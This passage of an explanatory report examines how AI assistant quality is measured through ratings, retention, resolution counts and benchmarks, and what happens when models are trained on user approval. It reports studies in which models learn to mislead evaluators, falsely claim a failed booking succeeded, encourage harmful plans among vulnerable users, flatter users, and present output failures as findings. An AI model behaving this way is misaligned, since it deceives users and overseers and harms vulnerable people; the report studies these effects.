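Models given only the question and the two answers predicted the worker's preference about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. Adding mouse and eye movements raised accuracy to 64%, with the mouse data contributing more. People need to scroll through long answers, so mouse movement roughly tracks how far they have read. Workers tended to spend more time on an answer they liked and to read more of it.

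The researchers then used these predictions to train eight small models, and an LLM judge rated the models' answers on a ten-point scale before and after training. Ratings rose by 0.35 points when the predictions used mouse movements and text lengths, and by 0.12 points when they used the text of the answers. A much smaller check with human raters also favored the predictions that used movements. Training on the workers' stated preferences raised ratings by only 0.11 points. The movement-based predictions may have worked better than the preferences they were meant to predict because they came with confidence levels, which let training give more weight to clear cases.

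For a product team, the main limitation is that the software predicts which answers people prefer, not whether they are correct. The workers chose unfamiliar topics, and Chang and colleagues note that the answers usually had no errors that a newcomer would notice. A fluent false answer could therefore keep someone reading to the end as well as a true one. Reading time is also ambiguous, since a customer may linger over a returns policy because it is useful or because it is confusing.

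Chang and colleagues warn that their work might encourage companies to track people's mouse or eye movements without consent. Users choose to give a thumbs rating, but few would expect their mouse movements to count as an opinion too.

### Approval in conversations that may mislead users

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence from a live product that users can approve of answers that may harm them. The researchers used automated tools to analyze 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They looked for conversations with "reality distortion potential", meaning they could lead the user to form false beliefs, and for cases where users handed over to Claude moral judgments, or decisions and actions that depended on their own values.

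Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common of the three severe types, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Problems were more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. In some of them, Claude endorsed elaborate stories of persecution with words like "CONFIRMED". In others, it called people it had never interacted with "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship.

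The ratings come from a separate set of conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, on which users had submitted feedback. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. A team that tuned Claude to raise its thumbs-up rate would therefore have had some incentive to produce more such conversations.

Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what a person believed or did afterwards. They also acknowledge that the ratings could reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else, in which case some users might stand by their approval later. But some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and came back with regrets, writing things like "it wasn't me". Any thumbs-up they gave when the draft appeared would still count as a success.

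Topic may account for part of the higher ratings. The problems were concentrated in personal conversations, and OpenAI's study found the best ratio of good to bad interactions in self-expression. If people generally rate personal conversations higher, flagged conversations would have above-average ratings even if users didn't prefer the flagged behavior. Comparing flagged and unflagged conversations about the same kind of problem would give a better estimate of the behavior's effect on ratings. Cheng and colleagues avoided this difficulty by randomly assigning people to approving or disapproving replies, and they also found that people rated approving replies higher.

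The share of moderate and severe cases in the feedback data rose over the year, particularly after May 2025. New Claude models were released around the same time, but Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to them. Different people may have started leaving feedback, or users may have come to trust AI with more personal matters. Any team that tracks rated conversations over time faces the same uncertainty, because the people who leave ratings can change from month to month.

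Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. On artificial prompts, it sometimes preferred the reply with more potential to mislead the user or take over a decision. A company therefore can't assume that replacing users' ratings with such a model removes the problem.

### Return visits

People can click thumbs-up out of politeness, but they are less likely to keep using a product that doesn't help them. This is the main argument for measuring quality by retention, the share of users still active after a given period. Retention covers every user, including those who never rate anything, and it gives people time to discover that an answer was wrong.

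There is some evidence that return visits reflect more than novelty. The people who first signed up for ChatGPT sent somewhat fewer messages over 2023, but their use began growing again in late 2024 and reached a new high by mid-2025. OpenAI attributes such growth to better models and to users finding new things to do with them. Novelty is unlikely to explain it after more than two years.

Han and colleagues compared users' first-day reactions to Meta AI with whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later, adjusting for how many requests they made and how many images they generated on the first day. Users whose rate of hearts was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. If 30% of users would normally stay, these differences would change that share to about 31.6%,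 31.0% and 28.5%, respectively.

These links are real but small, and they do not show that good answers bring people back. Someone who already likes chatbots may both leave hearts and return. A pleasant but false answer could also lead someone to leave a heart and return.

Retention is also slow to measure and hard to predict, which pushes teams toward faster signals. Han and colleagues trained a model to predict hearts, and its average scores for ten versions of Meta AI had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts in live tests. They warn that long-term signals such as retention are much harder to model, and that their heart predictor, used alone, would put too much weight on a positive tone. A team that chooses hearts because they correlate with retention might therefore end up selecting for cheerful responses.

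For some products, a return visit is a bad sign. Suppose 1,000 customers ask a support assistant for help. Of those whose problem is solved, 10% come back within a week about something else. Of those whose problem is not solved, 60% come back to try again. If the assistant solves 90% of the problems, 150 customers (15%) return. If it gets worse and solves 80%, the number returning rises to 200 (20%). A support team can check for this by counting how many returning customers ask about the same order. Return visits are a better sign for a programming assistant, because a developer has new work each day and can easily switch to another tool.

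### Time spent and heavy use

Time spent is even harder to interpret than return visits. In *How Does Conversation Length Impact User's Satisfaction?* (2024), people asked questions suited to discussion, such as matters of opinion. Their average satisfaction was 3.44 out of 5 for the shortest of three kinds of conversation, 3.57 for the next and 4.33 for the longest. Only the longest kind scored higher than an ordinary assistant, which scored 3.64. A customer asking about a late refund, by contrast, is unlikely to enjoy seven rounds of questions.

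Tuning a chatbot for long conversations can encourage unwelcome behavior. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) tested chatbots tuned to signals from earlier conversations. Annotators preferred some of the versions tuned for length to the baseline, but these versions also tended to make more controversial or unfriendly remarks. The version tuned to get any reply made the most controversial remarks, perhaps because provoking people often gets them to answer.

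Some of the longest conversations that Sharma and colleagues describe would score very well on time spent. In one group, users asked Claude to write their romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. They sent the messages with little or no change and returned immediately for the next instruction. In another, users treated Claude as an authority and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Sharma and colleagues separately counted signs of vulnerability, which were severe in about one in 300 conversations.

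In studies of ChatGPT by OpenAI and MIT Media Lab, people who used it the most each day tended to report worse well-being, such as more loneliness. MIT Media Lab advises against generalizing the results, because people and chatbots interact in complex ways that vary from person to person. Most heavy users of an assistant may be getting a lot of work done.

Observation alone cannot show whether heavy chatbot use makes people lonely. Lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often, or an event such as losing a job could leave someone with more free time and less company. An A/B test can show that a new version causes people to return more, and a company may weigh that when deciding whether to release it, as OpenAI did with its April 2025 GPT-4o update. But the test doesn't measure whether the extra visits did people any good. To find out, researchers must also measure something in users' lives,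 as Ibrahim and colleagues did in their three-week study.

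## Field checks: task success compared with real outcomes

A customer who comes back may have a new question or the same unsolved problem. Task success should distinguish the two, because it depends on whether the refund arrived or the program works. But most teams can't observe the outcome, so they infer it from something they can record, such as the end of a chat or a passed test. In customer service, coding and office work, later or independent checks sometimes contradict these inferences.

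### How support software counts a resolution

The containment rate includes customers who gave up, while a resolution rate is supposed to include only solved problems. Intercom charges businesses $0.99 for each resolution by its support assistant, Fin, so it publishes detailed rules for counting them. It charges the same for confirmed resolutions, in which the customer replies to Fin's last answer with something like "Ok thanks", and assumed resolutions, in which the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help.

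Intercom records no resolution if Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer never replies. The business also pays nothing if Fin detects frustration and passes the customer to staff. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom deducts the resolution. But if a frustrated customer just leaves after an answer, Intercom counts and bills a resolution.

| What happens | Contained? | Fin resolution? | Did Fin solve the problem? |
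|---|---|---|---|
| Fin answers correctly and the customer leaves | Yes | Yes, assumed | Yes |
| Fin answers wrongly and the customer believes it and says thanks | Yes | Yes, confirmed | No |
| Fin gives a useless answer and the customer gives up | Yes | Yes, assumed | No |
| Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer leaves | Yes | No | No |
| An employee corrects Fin before the customer asks for help | No | Yes, assumed | No |
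| The customer asks for a person and gets one | No | No | No |

Even a confirmed resolution only shows that the customer was satisfied at the time. A customer who wrongly insists that a warranty covers water damage will probably say thanks if the assistant agrees. If the assistant says no, the customer may ask for a person, and the conversation no longer counts as a resolution. Sycophantic answers therefore tend to raise both the resolution count and the vendor's revenue. The customer may discover the mistake weeks later and phone the shop, but the deduction rule mentions only customers who return to the same conversation.

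The fifth row comes from *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, a complaint by bosbeest on Intercom's forum. Staff at bosbeest's business noticed wrong answers and replied before the customer could ask for a person, but Intercom still billed a resolution. In another post, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a business checked four weeks of tickets by hand. Fin had taken part in 40, and Intercom marked 16 as resolved, but Fin had not solved 9 of those, so the true resolution rate was 17.5%, not 40%. Sixteen tickets from one dissatisfied business don't show how common the problem is, but the check was simple enough for any support team to repeat.

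Intercom (2026) reports an average resolution rate of 67% across more than 7,000 teams, rising every month. The rate could rise because Fin solves more problems or because more customers leave quietly. Suppose 25 of the 67 points are confirmed resolutions and 42 are assumed. If all the confirmed resolutions are genuine but half the assumed ones are failures, Fin solves 46% of problems. Fin's report lists the confirmed and assumed rates separately, so a business can see which is growing.

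Intercom also charges for some handovers, such as when a business tells Fin to collect a customer's details and then pass the case to staff. These handovers do not count toward the resolution rate. Paying for them makes some sense because a handover can be the right result, as it often was for version A of the support assistant.

### Klarna's first month

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, introduced a support assistant built with OpenAI in early 2024. After one month, Klarna (2024) announced that the assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's support chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. The company also reported that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, that they resolved their issues in under 2 minutes instead of 11, and that repeat inquiries fell by 25%. Klarna expected the assistant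 to add $40 million to its profit that year. OpenAI published the same figures in a customer success story, and Fortune (2024) linked them to a change in whom Klarna was hiring.

The fall in repeat inquiries is the most informative of these figures, because people who get a wrong answer often have to ask again. But a month is short for a payments company, whose customers may discover a mistake only when the next bill arrives. Also, if the assistant took the simple questions and left the difficult third to people, it would have been faster and had fewer repeat inquiries even without giving better answers.

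The figure of 700 agents measures labor replaced and doesn't show how many problems were solved. It also depends heavily on the counting method. Dividing 2.3 million conversations among 700 people gives about 3,300 each. In a month of 160 working hours, that leaves about three minutes per conversation, well below the 11 minutes customers had previously needed. The 700-agent and 11-minute figures could both be right if agents handle several chats at once or if the 11 minutes include waiting.

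In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given too much weight to cost and quality had suffered. Klarna kept the assistant but began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a person.

Klarna had measured satisfaction from the start, but an average can hide a decline for the customers who most need help. Suppose everyone used to rate support 4.4 out of 5. If 90% of customers now rate it 4.5 and the 10% with complicated problems rate it 3.5, the average is still 4.4. It is unclear whether this happened at Klarna, but a separate score for complicated cases would have revealed it.

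### Commonwealth Bank's call count

In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would replace 45 customer service roles with an AI voice bot, according to Information Age. Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots* reports that the bank had said the bot reduced calls by 2,000 a week. Staff disagreed: calls were increasing, and the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*. The union took the bank to the national workplace tribunal over its call figures.

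The bank reversed the cuts in August. In a statement quoted in HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*, the bank said that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. It apologized to the employees.

That statement doesn't settle whether calls rose, and both sides' figures could be true. If the bot handled 2,000 calls a week but customers made 3,000 more than before, staff would have 1,000 more to answer. To decide how many staff it needed, the bank had to know how many calls still reached them and how long callers waited, and a count of calls the bot handled measures neither. Overtime was a useful outside check because it came from payroll and staffing, not from the software being judged.

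### Code that passes tests but would not be merged

Task success suits software well as a metric because tests are quick to run. Many benchmarks use open-source projects, where anyone can propose a change and maintainers decide whether to merge it into the main code. SWE-bench Verified, for years the best-known of these benchmarks, has 500 tasks from 12 Python projects. A model reads a problem description and changes the code. It passes if the change satisfies the tests written for the original human fix and doesn't break the older tests.

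METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers whether they would accept 296 code changes written by five models released from 2024 to 2025. Most of the changes had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had once merged, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, perhaps partly because they were judging old problems without their usual automated checks.

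METR scaled the models' results to allow for this. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's changes, METR reports 50%, because 34 is half of 68. After this adjustment, the models' success rates still averaged 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the tests, and maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

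Maintainers rejected some changes for wordy code or for not following the project's style, and others because they broke something else or did not fix the original problem. The second group is close to confident errors, because the tests pass and the developer has no obvious reason to look again. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, pass rates rose a lot, but so did the number of passing changes that maintainers considered faulty in their main function.

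The models had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. Current models are also much stronger than Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest one METR tested, so the gap may be quite different in size today.

### When the tests are wrong

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests accepted only one particular implementation. One test required a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never named. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description did not mention.

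These faults affect about 82 of the 500 tasks. If a model without inside knowledge failed all of them, it could score at most about 84%, and the best score at the time was already 80.9%.

OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each recall details of some SWE-bench Verified tasks or their solutions from training. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

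METR found far fewer wrongly rejected changes. Maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found valid changes for only one problem. But OpenAI was checking whether the tests were fair on tasks that a model kept failing. METR was checking whether particular changes were good, and a change that fails an unfair test can still be wrong.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, some because the tests let incomplete work through. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, so even if it passed every sound task, it must have passed at least about a third of the broken ones. Those passes could come from incomplete fixes, lucky guesses or memorized solutions.

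A company's own tests can have the same problems. If engineers fine-tune an assistant on past conversations and then test it on some of the same ones, the score partly measures memory. If the expected answer includes one agent's wording, the test may reject a better reply.

### Asking whether a maintainer would merge it

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around whether a project's maintainers would merge a change. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped write the tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. They divided their requirements into blockers, which would stop them from merging a change, and lesser points such as readability. A change that violates any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, the score depends on how many requirements it meets and how important each one is.

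Some of the checks cover what ordinary tests miss. One runs the tests the agent wrote on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. A test that passes there would not have caught the bug. Another checks that the agent changed only the necessary parts of the project.

The task writers also tested their own graders. Each wrote a lazy or incorrect solution to see whether it could pass, then a correct but unusual one to see whether the grader would reject it. A support team could test its LLM judge the same way, with a polished but false answer and a clumsy but true one.

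Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) adds larger tasks and more blockers. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting unstated requirements that a careful engineer would infer. For example, if a request mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a related place, the agent should fix both. The table gives scores for five of the eight models in Cognition's comparison.

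| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

All eight models scored within 11 points of each other on the earlier version, but were up to 28 points apart on the new one, and SWE-2 fell from third to sixth. Thoroughness may explain part of this, but the tasks also became larger and more varied. Anthropic has since reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2.

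The scores can understate the share of changes that maintainers would merge, because a change that passes every blocker scores at most 100% and any other change scores zero. An average score of 45.5% therefore means that at least 45.5% of attempts passed every blocker.

FrontierCode is still a proxy. Maintainers wrote the requirements, but they don't review each new change, and an LLM grades some of the requirements. Keeping the tasks private makes them harder for models to memorize but also makes the grading harder for outsiders to check. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels the previous version "Not enough info".

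### Whether developers notice being slower

Many companies want agents mainly to save time, and users' impressions are a poor way to measure that. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed, but afterwards they estimated that it had made them about 20% faster.

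METR suggests that the slowdown in that trial is slightly less surprising if many changes that pass tests still need work. The result is now old, and it applied to experts working on familiar code. METR began a follow-up later in 2025, but many developers did not want to do tasks without AI, and some held back the tasks they most wanted to use it for. METR therefore considered the new estimates unreliable, although it thought AI had probably begun to speed developers up by early 2026. As a tool becomes more useful, fewer people are willing to work without it, so a company should compare work with and without the tool early.

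### Office work graded by hand

Most office work has no equivalent of a software test, so someone has to read it. Epoch's staff did this with models' attempts at the staff's own tasks. In the October 2026 round, Hong and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to run a small experiment on other models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A checklist that required only a clear finding would have passed the report despite this error.

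GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, the two models that scored 65% in that round, were also close on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Lee gives their scores as 166 and 164 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. In November, Hong tested their successors, which again roughly tied on the index. A company choosing between them by the index would have seen no reason to prefer either, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%.

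Epoch's ranking doesn't necessarily apply elsewhere. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, although it rates the model poorly at software engineering. Both tests are meant to represent real work, yet they rank these two models in opposite order. For a company that handles refunds, a few dozen of its own cases are probably a better guide than either ranking.

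Hong also found that models preferred their own work to better work by people, so asking a model whether it has finished the job properly is not an independent check.

Hand grading can also show that a task is ready for automation. Epoch dropped one chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step.

### One success and repeated success

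A model that is usually right may be good enough for making a chart that someone will look at before publishing it, but that is less reassuring for a support assistant whose answers go straight to customers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of reliability with 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The questions come in families of four close variants.

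The five best models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single try. The average fell to 85.8% when Kelly and colleagues required models to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and variants. But each of these models got at least one of four answers right in every question family.

These figures help show how a product is unreliable. For example, two assistants could each answer 97% of questions correctly, with one making mistakes at random and the other always failing on the same 3% of topics.

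| | Random mistakes | Same topics every time |
|---|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 97% | 97% |
| Right at least once in four tries | Nearly 100% | 97% |
| Right four times out of four | 89% | 97% |

The best models in the exam look more like the first assistant, since they didn't always fail on any family. Kalai and colleagues tested a fix in which the model abstains when its repeated answers disagree. This would catch many of the first assistant's mistakes, but it wouldn't help the second assistant, which would give the same wrong answer every time. The second assistant's makers would need to find the missing document or faulty instruction.

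A product may have both problems. Consistency alone can mislead, since an assistant that always says refunds take three days is perfectly consistent even if they take three weeks. Repeated trials are useful only if the team also knows the right answer.

### Building a sounder measure, and what it costs

A good success measure starts with a check that neither the assistant nor its makers control. For a support team, that could be the payment system, phone records or a reviewer from outside the product team. The check should come late enough for mistakes to appear, and it should count harm separately because doing so can reverse the ranking of two versions, as with versions A and B of the support assistant.

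A shop could pick 200 conversations at random each month from those its software marked as resolved. Thirty days later, a reviewer would look up each customer's refunds, complaints and later contacts, then mark the problem as solved, unsolved or made worse. At five minutes per conversation, this would take about 17 hours. If 80% of the problems were solved, the estimate would be accurate to within about six points. That is enough to discover whether a reported 67% resolution rate is badly inflated, but not to detect a small improvement.

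A sample of 200 is also likely to miss rare harm. If one conversation in 1,000 leads to serious harm, the sample has only an 18% chance of including a harmful one. So the team also needs to investigate complaints and reversed payments, even though these won't show how often harm occurs.

Waiting 30 days is impractical for a team that changes its prompt every week, but the team can use quick scores for most decisions and use the delayed check to test those scores. If the resolution rate rises for three months while the share of problems actually solved doesn't, the team should stop using the resolution rate to choose releases. Keeping a small, randomly chosen group of customers on the old version makes this comparison much more reliable, but those customers may have a worse product for longer.

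Repeating tests is simpler because teams can do it before release. Running 150 questions four times means 600 answers to generate and grade, so a team on a tight budget could repeat only the questions where a mistake would cost customers money.

Few companies could put as much work into their checks as went into FrontierCode. At 40 hours each, its original 150 tasks took at least 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. Many products need far less. If an assistant suggests titles for a document, the user can judge them at once, and a bad one does little damage. A delayed check is much more useful for an assistant that explains warranties or moves money, since its users may have no way to spot a mistake until it has harmed them.

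## Training experiments: what happens when models learn from user approval

Ratings and return visits describe the version of a product that users already have. When a company uses them to decide how the next version will behave, it creates a feedback loop. Take the customers who wrongly insist that a warranty covers water damage:

1. The assistant corrects some of these customers and agrees with others.
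2. A few customers react, and those who got agreement react more favorably.
3. The company turns the reactions into a score.
4. It uses the score to choose between versions or to train the model.
5. The new version agrees more often.
6. Some customers who dislike this leave or stop giving ratings, so the next reactions come from people who mind it less.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) offers some evidence for the last step. Some people who noticed sycophancy stopped conversing with the AI and used it only for practical tasks. Suppose 600 of a product's 1,000 regular raters like an agreeable assistant. If 120 of the other 400 leave, approval rises from 60% to about 68%, although the assistant hasn't changed.

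### Choosing a version and training on reactions

In an A/B test, people design the versions, and users' reactions determine which one wins. A bias in those reactions matters only if one of the versions happens to benefit from it. Training a model directly on user reactions, as OpenAI tried with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for a ChatGPT update in April 2025, can reinforce habits that no designer proposed.

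Training also selects for user approval far more strongly than A/B testing does. Han and colleagues trained a version of Meta AI to earn heart reactions, running about 10,000 training steps with 128 examples in each and selecting the best of four answers for each example. That comes to more than a million choices between answers, while the A/B test that followed compared three versions. The effects of repeated A/B tests can still accumulate, because each winner becomes the starting point for the next round.

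### Evaluators who approved more wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured how well people could judge a model's answers before and after the model was trained on a stand-in for human approval. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program.

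For the story questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study typically wrote only two or three simple tests.

Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They didn't know which answers came from the trained model. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

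| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, then 45.7% | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

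The model's accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. In the first row, evaluators of the trained model did worse than random guessing.

The model invented evidence for its answers to questions about stories both before and after training, but the evidence it invented after training was more relevant and consistent. The trained model also wrote programs that were harder to read, so the students relied more on their own simple tests, which the faulty programs often passed. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. Before training, the model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but an evaluator could easily spot its error.

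### A replication with the full story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training software cut off each story after 482 tokens (word fragments), although the average story had about 5,000. GPT-4o classified 86–88% of the questions as impossible to answer from what remained. The reward model received none of the story. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model learned to choose the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

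They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer base model and had it reason step by step. With the general reward, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. It had stayed near 50% in the original setup. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance.

This replication covered one of the three cases and did not repeat the human evaluations. The software had also cut off about a third of the programming problems. But in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a longer version of the critique, Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this cutoff explained most of the programming result. In a reply in the same paper, Wen and colleagues defend withholding the story from the reward model, arguing that people with limited time can't check long documents either.

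The original story results are therefore weak evidence about preference training in general, but they may still describe some LLM applications well. A customer asking about a warranty usually sees the question and the answer but not the policy, much as the reward model had no access to the story. If the assistant's search also fails to find the policy, training on customer approval can make its answers more persuasive but not more accurate.

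### Simulated users who reward harmful answers

Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training a model on users' reactions can teach it to mislead them. Carroll had already helped lead an experiment on this, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had language models play the users and rate the replies of a small model, Llama 3 8B. After each round, they trained the small model to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

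In one setting, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. The simulated users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the model reported it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users wanted support for harmful plans, such as returning to drug use, and the model learned to encourage them.

Real users are unlikely to all reward such encouragement, so the researchers repeated the experiment with only 2% of users doing so. They described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful plans among this 2% and to give everyone else appropriate advice. The effect did not depend on describing the users as gullible, so the model could use other clues in a conversation to identify them.

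A company could easily miss a model's targeting of vulnerable users, because a small sample of conversations may include none from the 2% who are vulnerable. Training on paid annotators' ratings carries less risk of such targeting, because the model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its answer.

### Competing for sales, votes and engagement

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates, or social media posts about news articles. Twenty simulated people with different personalities compared pairs of messages, and the model trained on the message most people preferred in each pair. In the version shown here, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

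GPT-4o then checked the messages for claims that contradicted or went beyond the source.

| Task | Model | Contests won against its untrained version | Messages with false claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91%, then 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28%, then 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70%, then 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08%, then 6.41% |
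| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66%, then 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78%, then 5.53% |

The study's summary reports these changes as relative increases, which can make small differences look large. The "14.0% rise in deceptive marketing" refers to Llama's sales pitches. If Llama wrote one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, the number of misleading pitches would have risen from about 23 to 27, which could easily be chance. The change in Qwen's social media posts, from about 17 to 49, is much too large to be chance.

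Llama's social media posts became more popular and contained fewer false claims, so greater popularity does not always mean lower accuracy. But the models' instructions to remain truthful did not prevent the increases in the other rows. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone.

El and Zou also showed pairs of sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. The simulated audience preferred it 55.9% of the time, so in this case, at least, the simulation predicted people's choices well.

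### Warmth and accuracy

Training on approval can also make a model friendlier. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tests how friendliness affects accuracy by training five models directly on warm replies. GPT-4o rewrote 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to make them warmer without changing their content, and the models learned to imitate the rewritten replies.

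The warm models' error rate rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The increase was largest on medical questions, at 8.6 points, and smallest on trivia, at 4.9. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness, and was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. The study's summary gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes particular combinations of model and question.

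Scores on standard benchmarks of general knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except that the smallest model's general knowledge score dropped. A company that relied on these benchmarks could have released a warm model without noticing the extra errors.

Any retraining can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that warmth caused the damage.

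*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes part of this explanation. Based on its control experiments, it attributes much of the damage to the training conversations, which differed from what the models normally handle, rather than to the warm rewriting. But models rewarded for empathy through reinforcement learning became more empathetic and worse at recalling facts. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain and probably depends as much on the training method as on the tone.

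### Training Meta AI to earn hearts

Han and colleagues tested training on heart reactions with real users at Meta. They used their heart predictor, which had learned from a million replies, as a reward model to train three versions of the assistant. All three had the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on hearts. In the A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

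| | No heart reward | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | About 1,000 | About 1,100 | About 1,280 |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score, from a reward model | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the lower weight and 28% with the higher one. The smaller gain is much less certain than the larger one. Its 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 19%, and the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one user can leave many hearts.

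People often leave a heart when they say goodbye, and in the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one, so the model trained on hearts learned to end conversations. In one example, the version with a lower weight on the heart reward answered a greeting with a goodbye. The higher-weight version sometimes repeated goodbyes over and over, for instance to a user typing gibberish. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the one trained without the heart reward. Per million replies, the higher-weight version gained about 280 hearts and said "bye" in about 20,800 more replies, or roughly 74 extra goodbyes for each extra heart.

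The researchers had anticipated that the model might earn hearts by writing longer replies, so they checked that the reward model had little preference for length. Reply length changed by no more than 2%. They had not anticipated the goodbyes, which they found only by reading what the trained model wrote.

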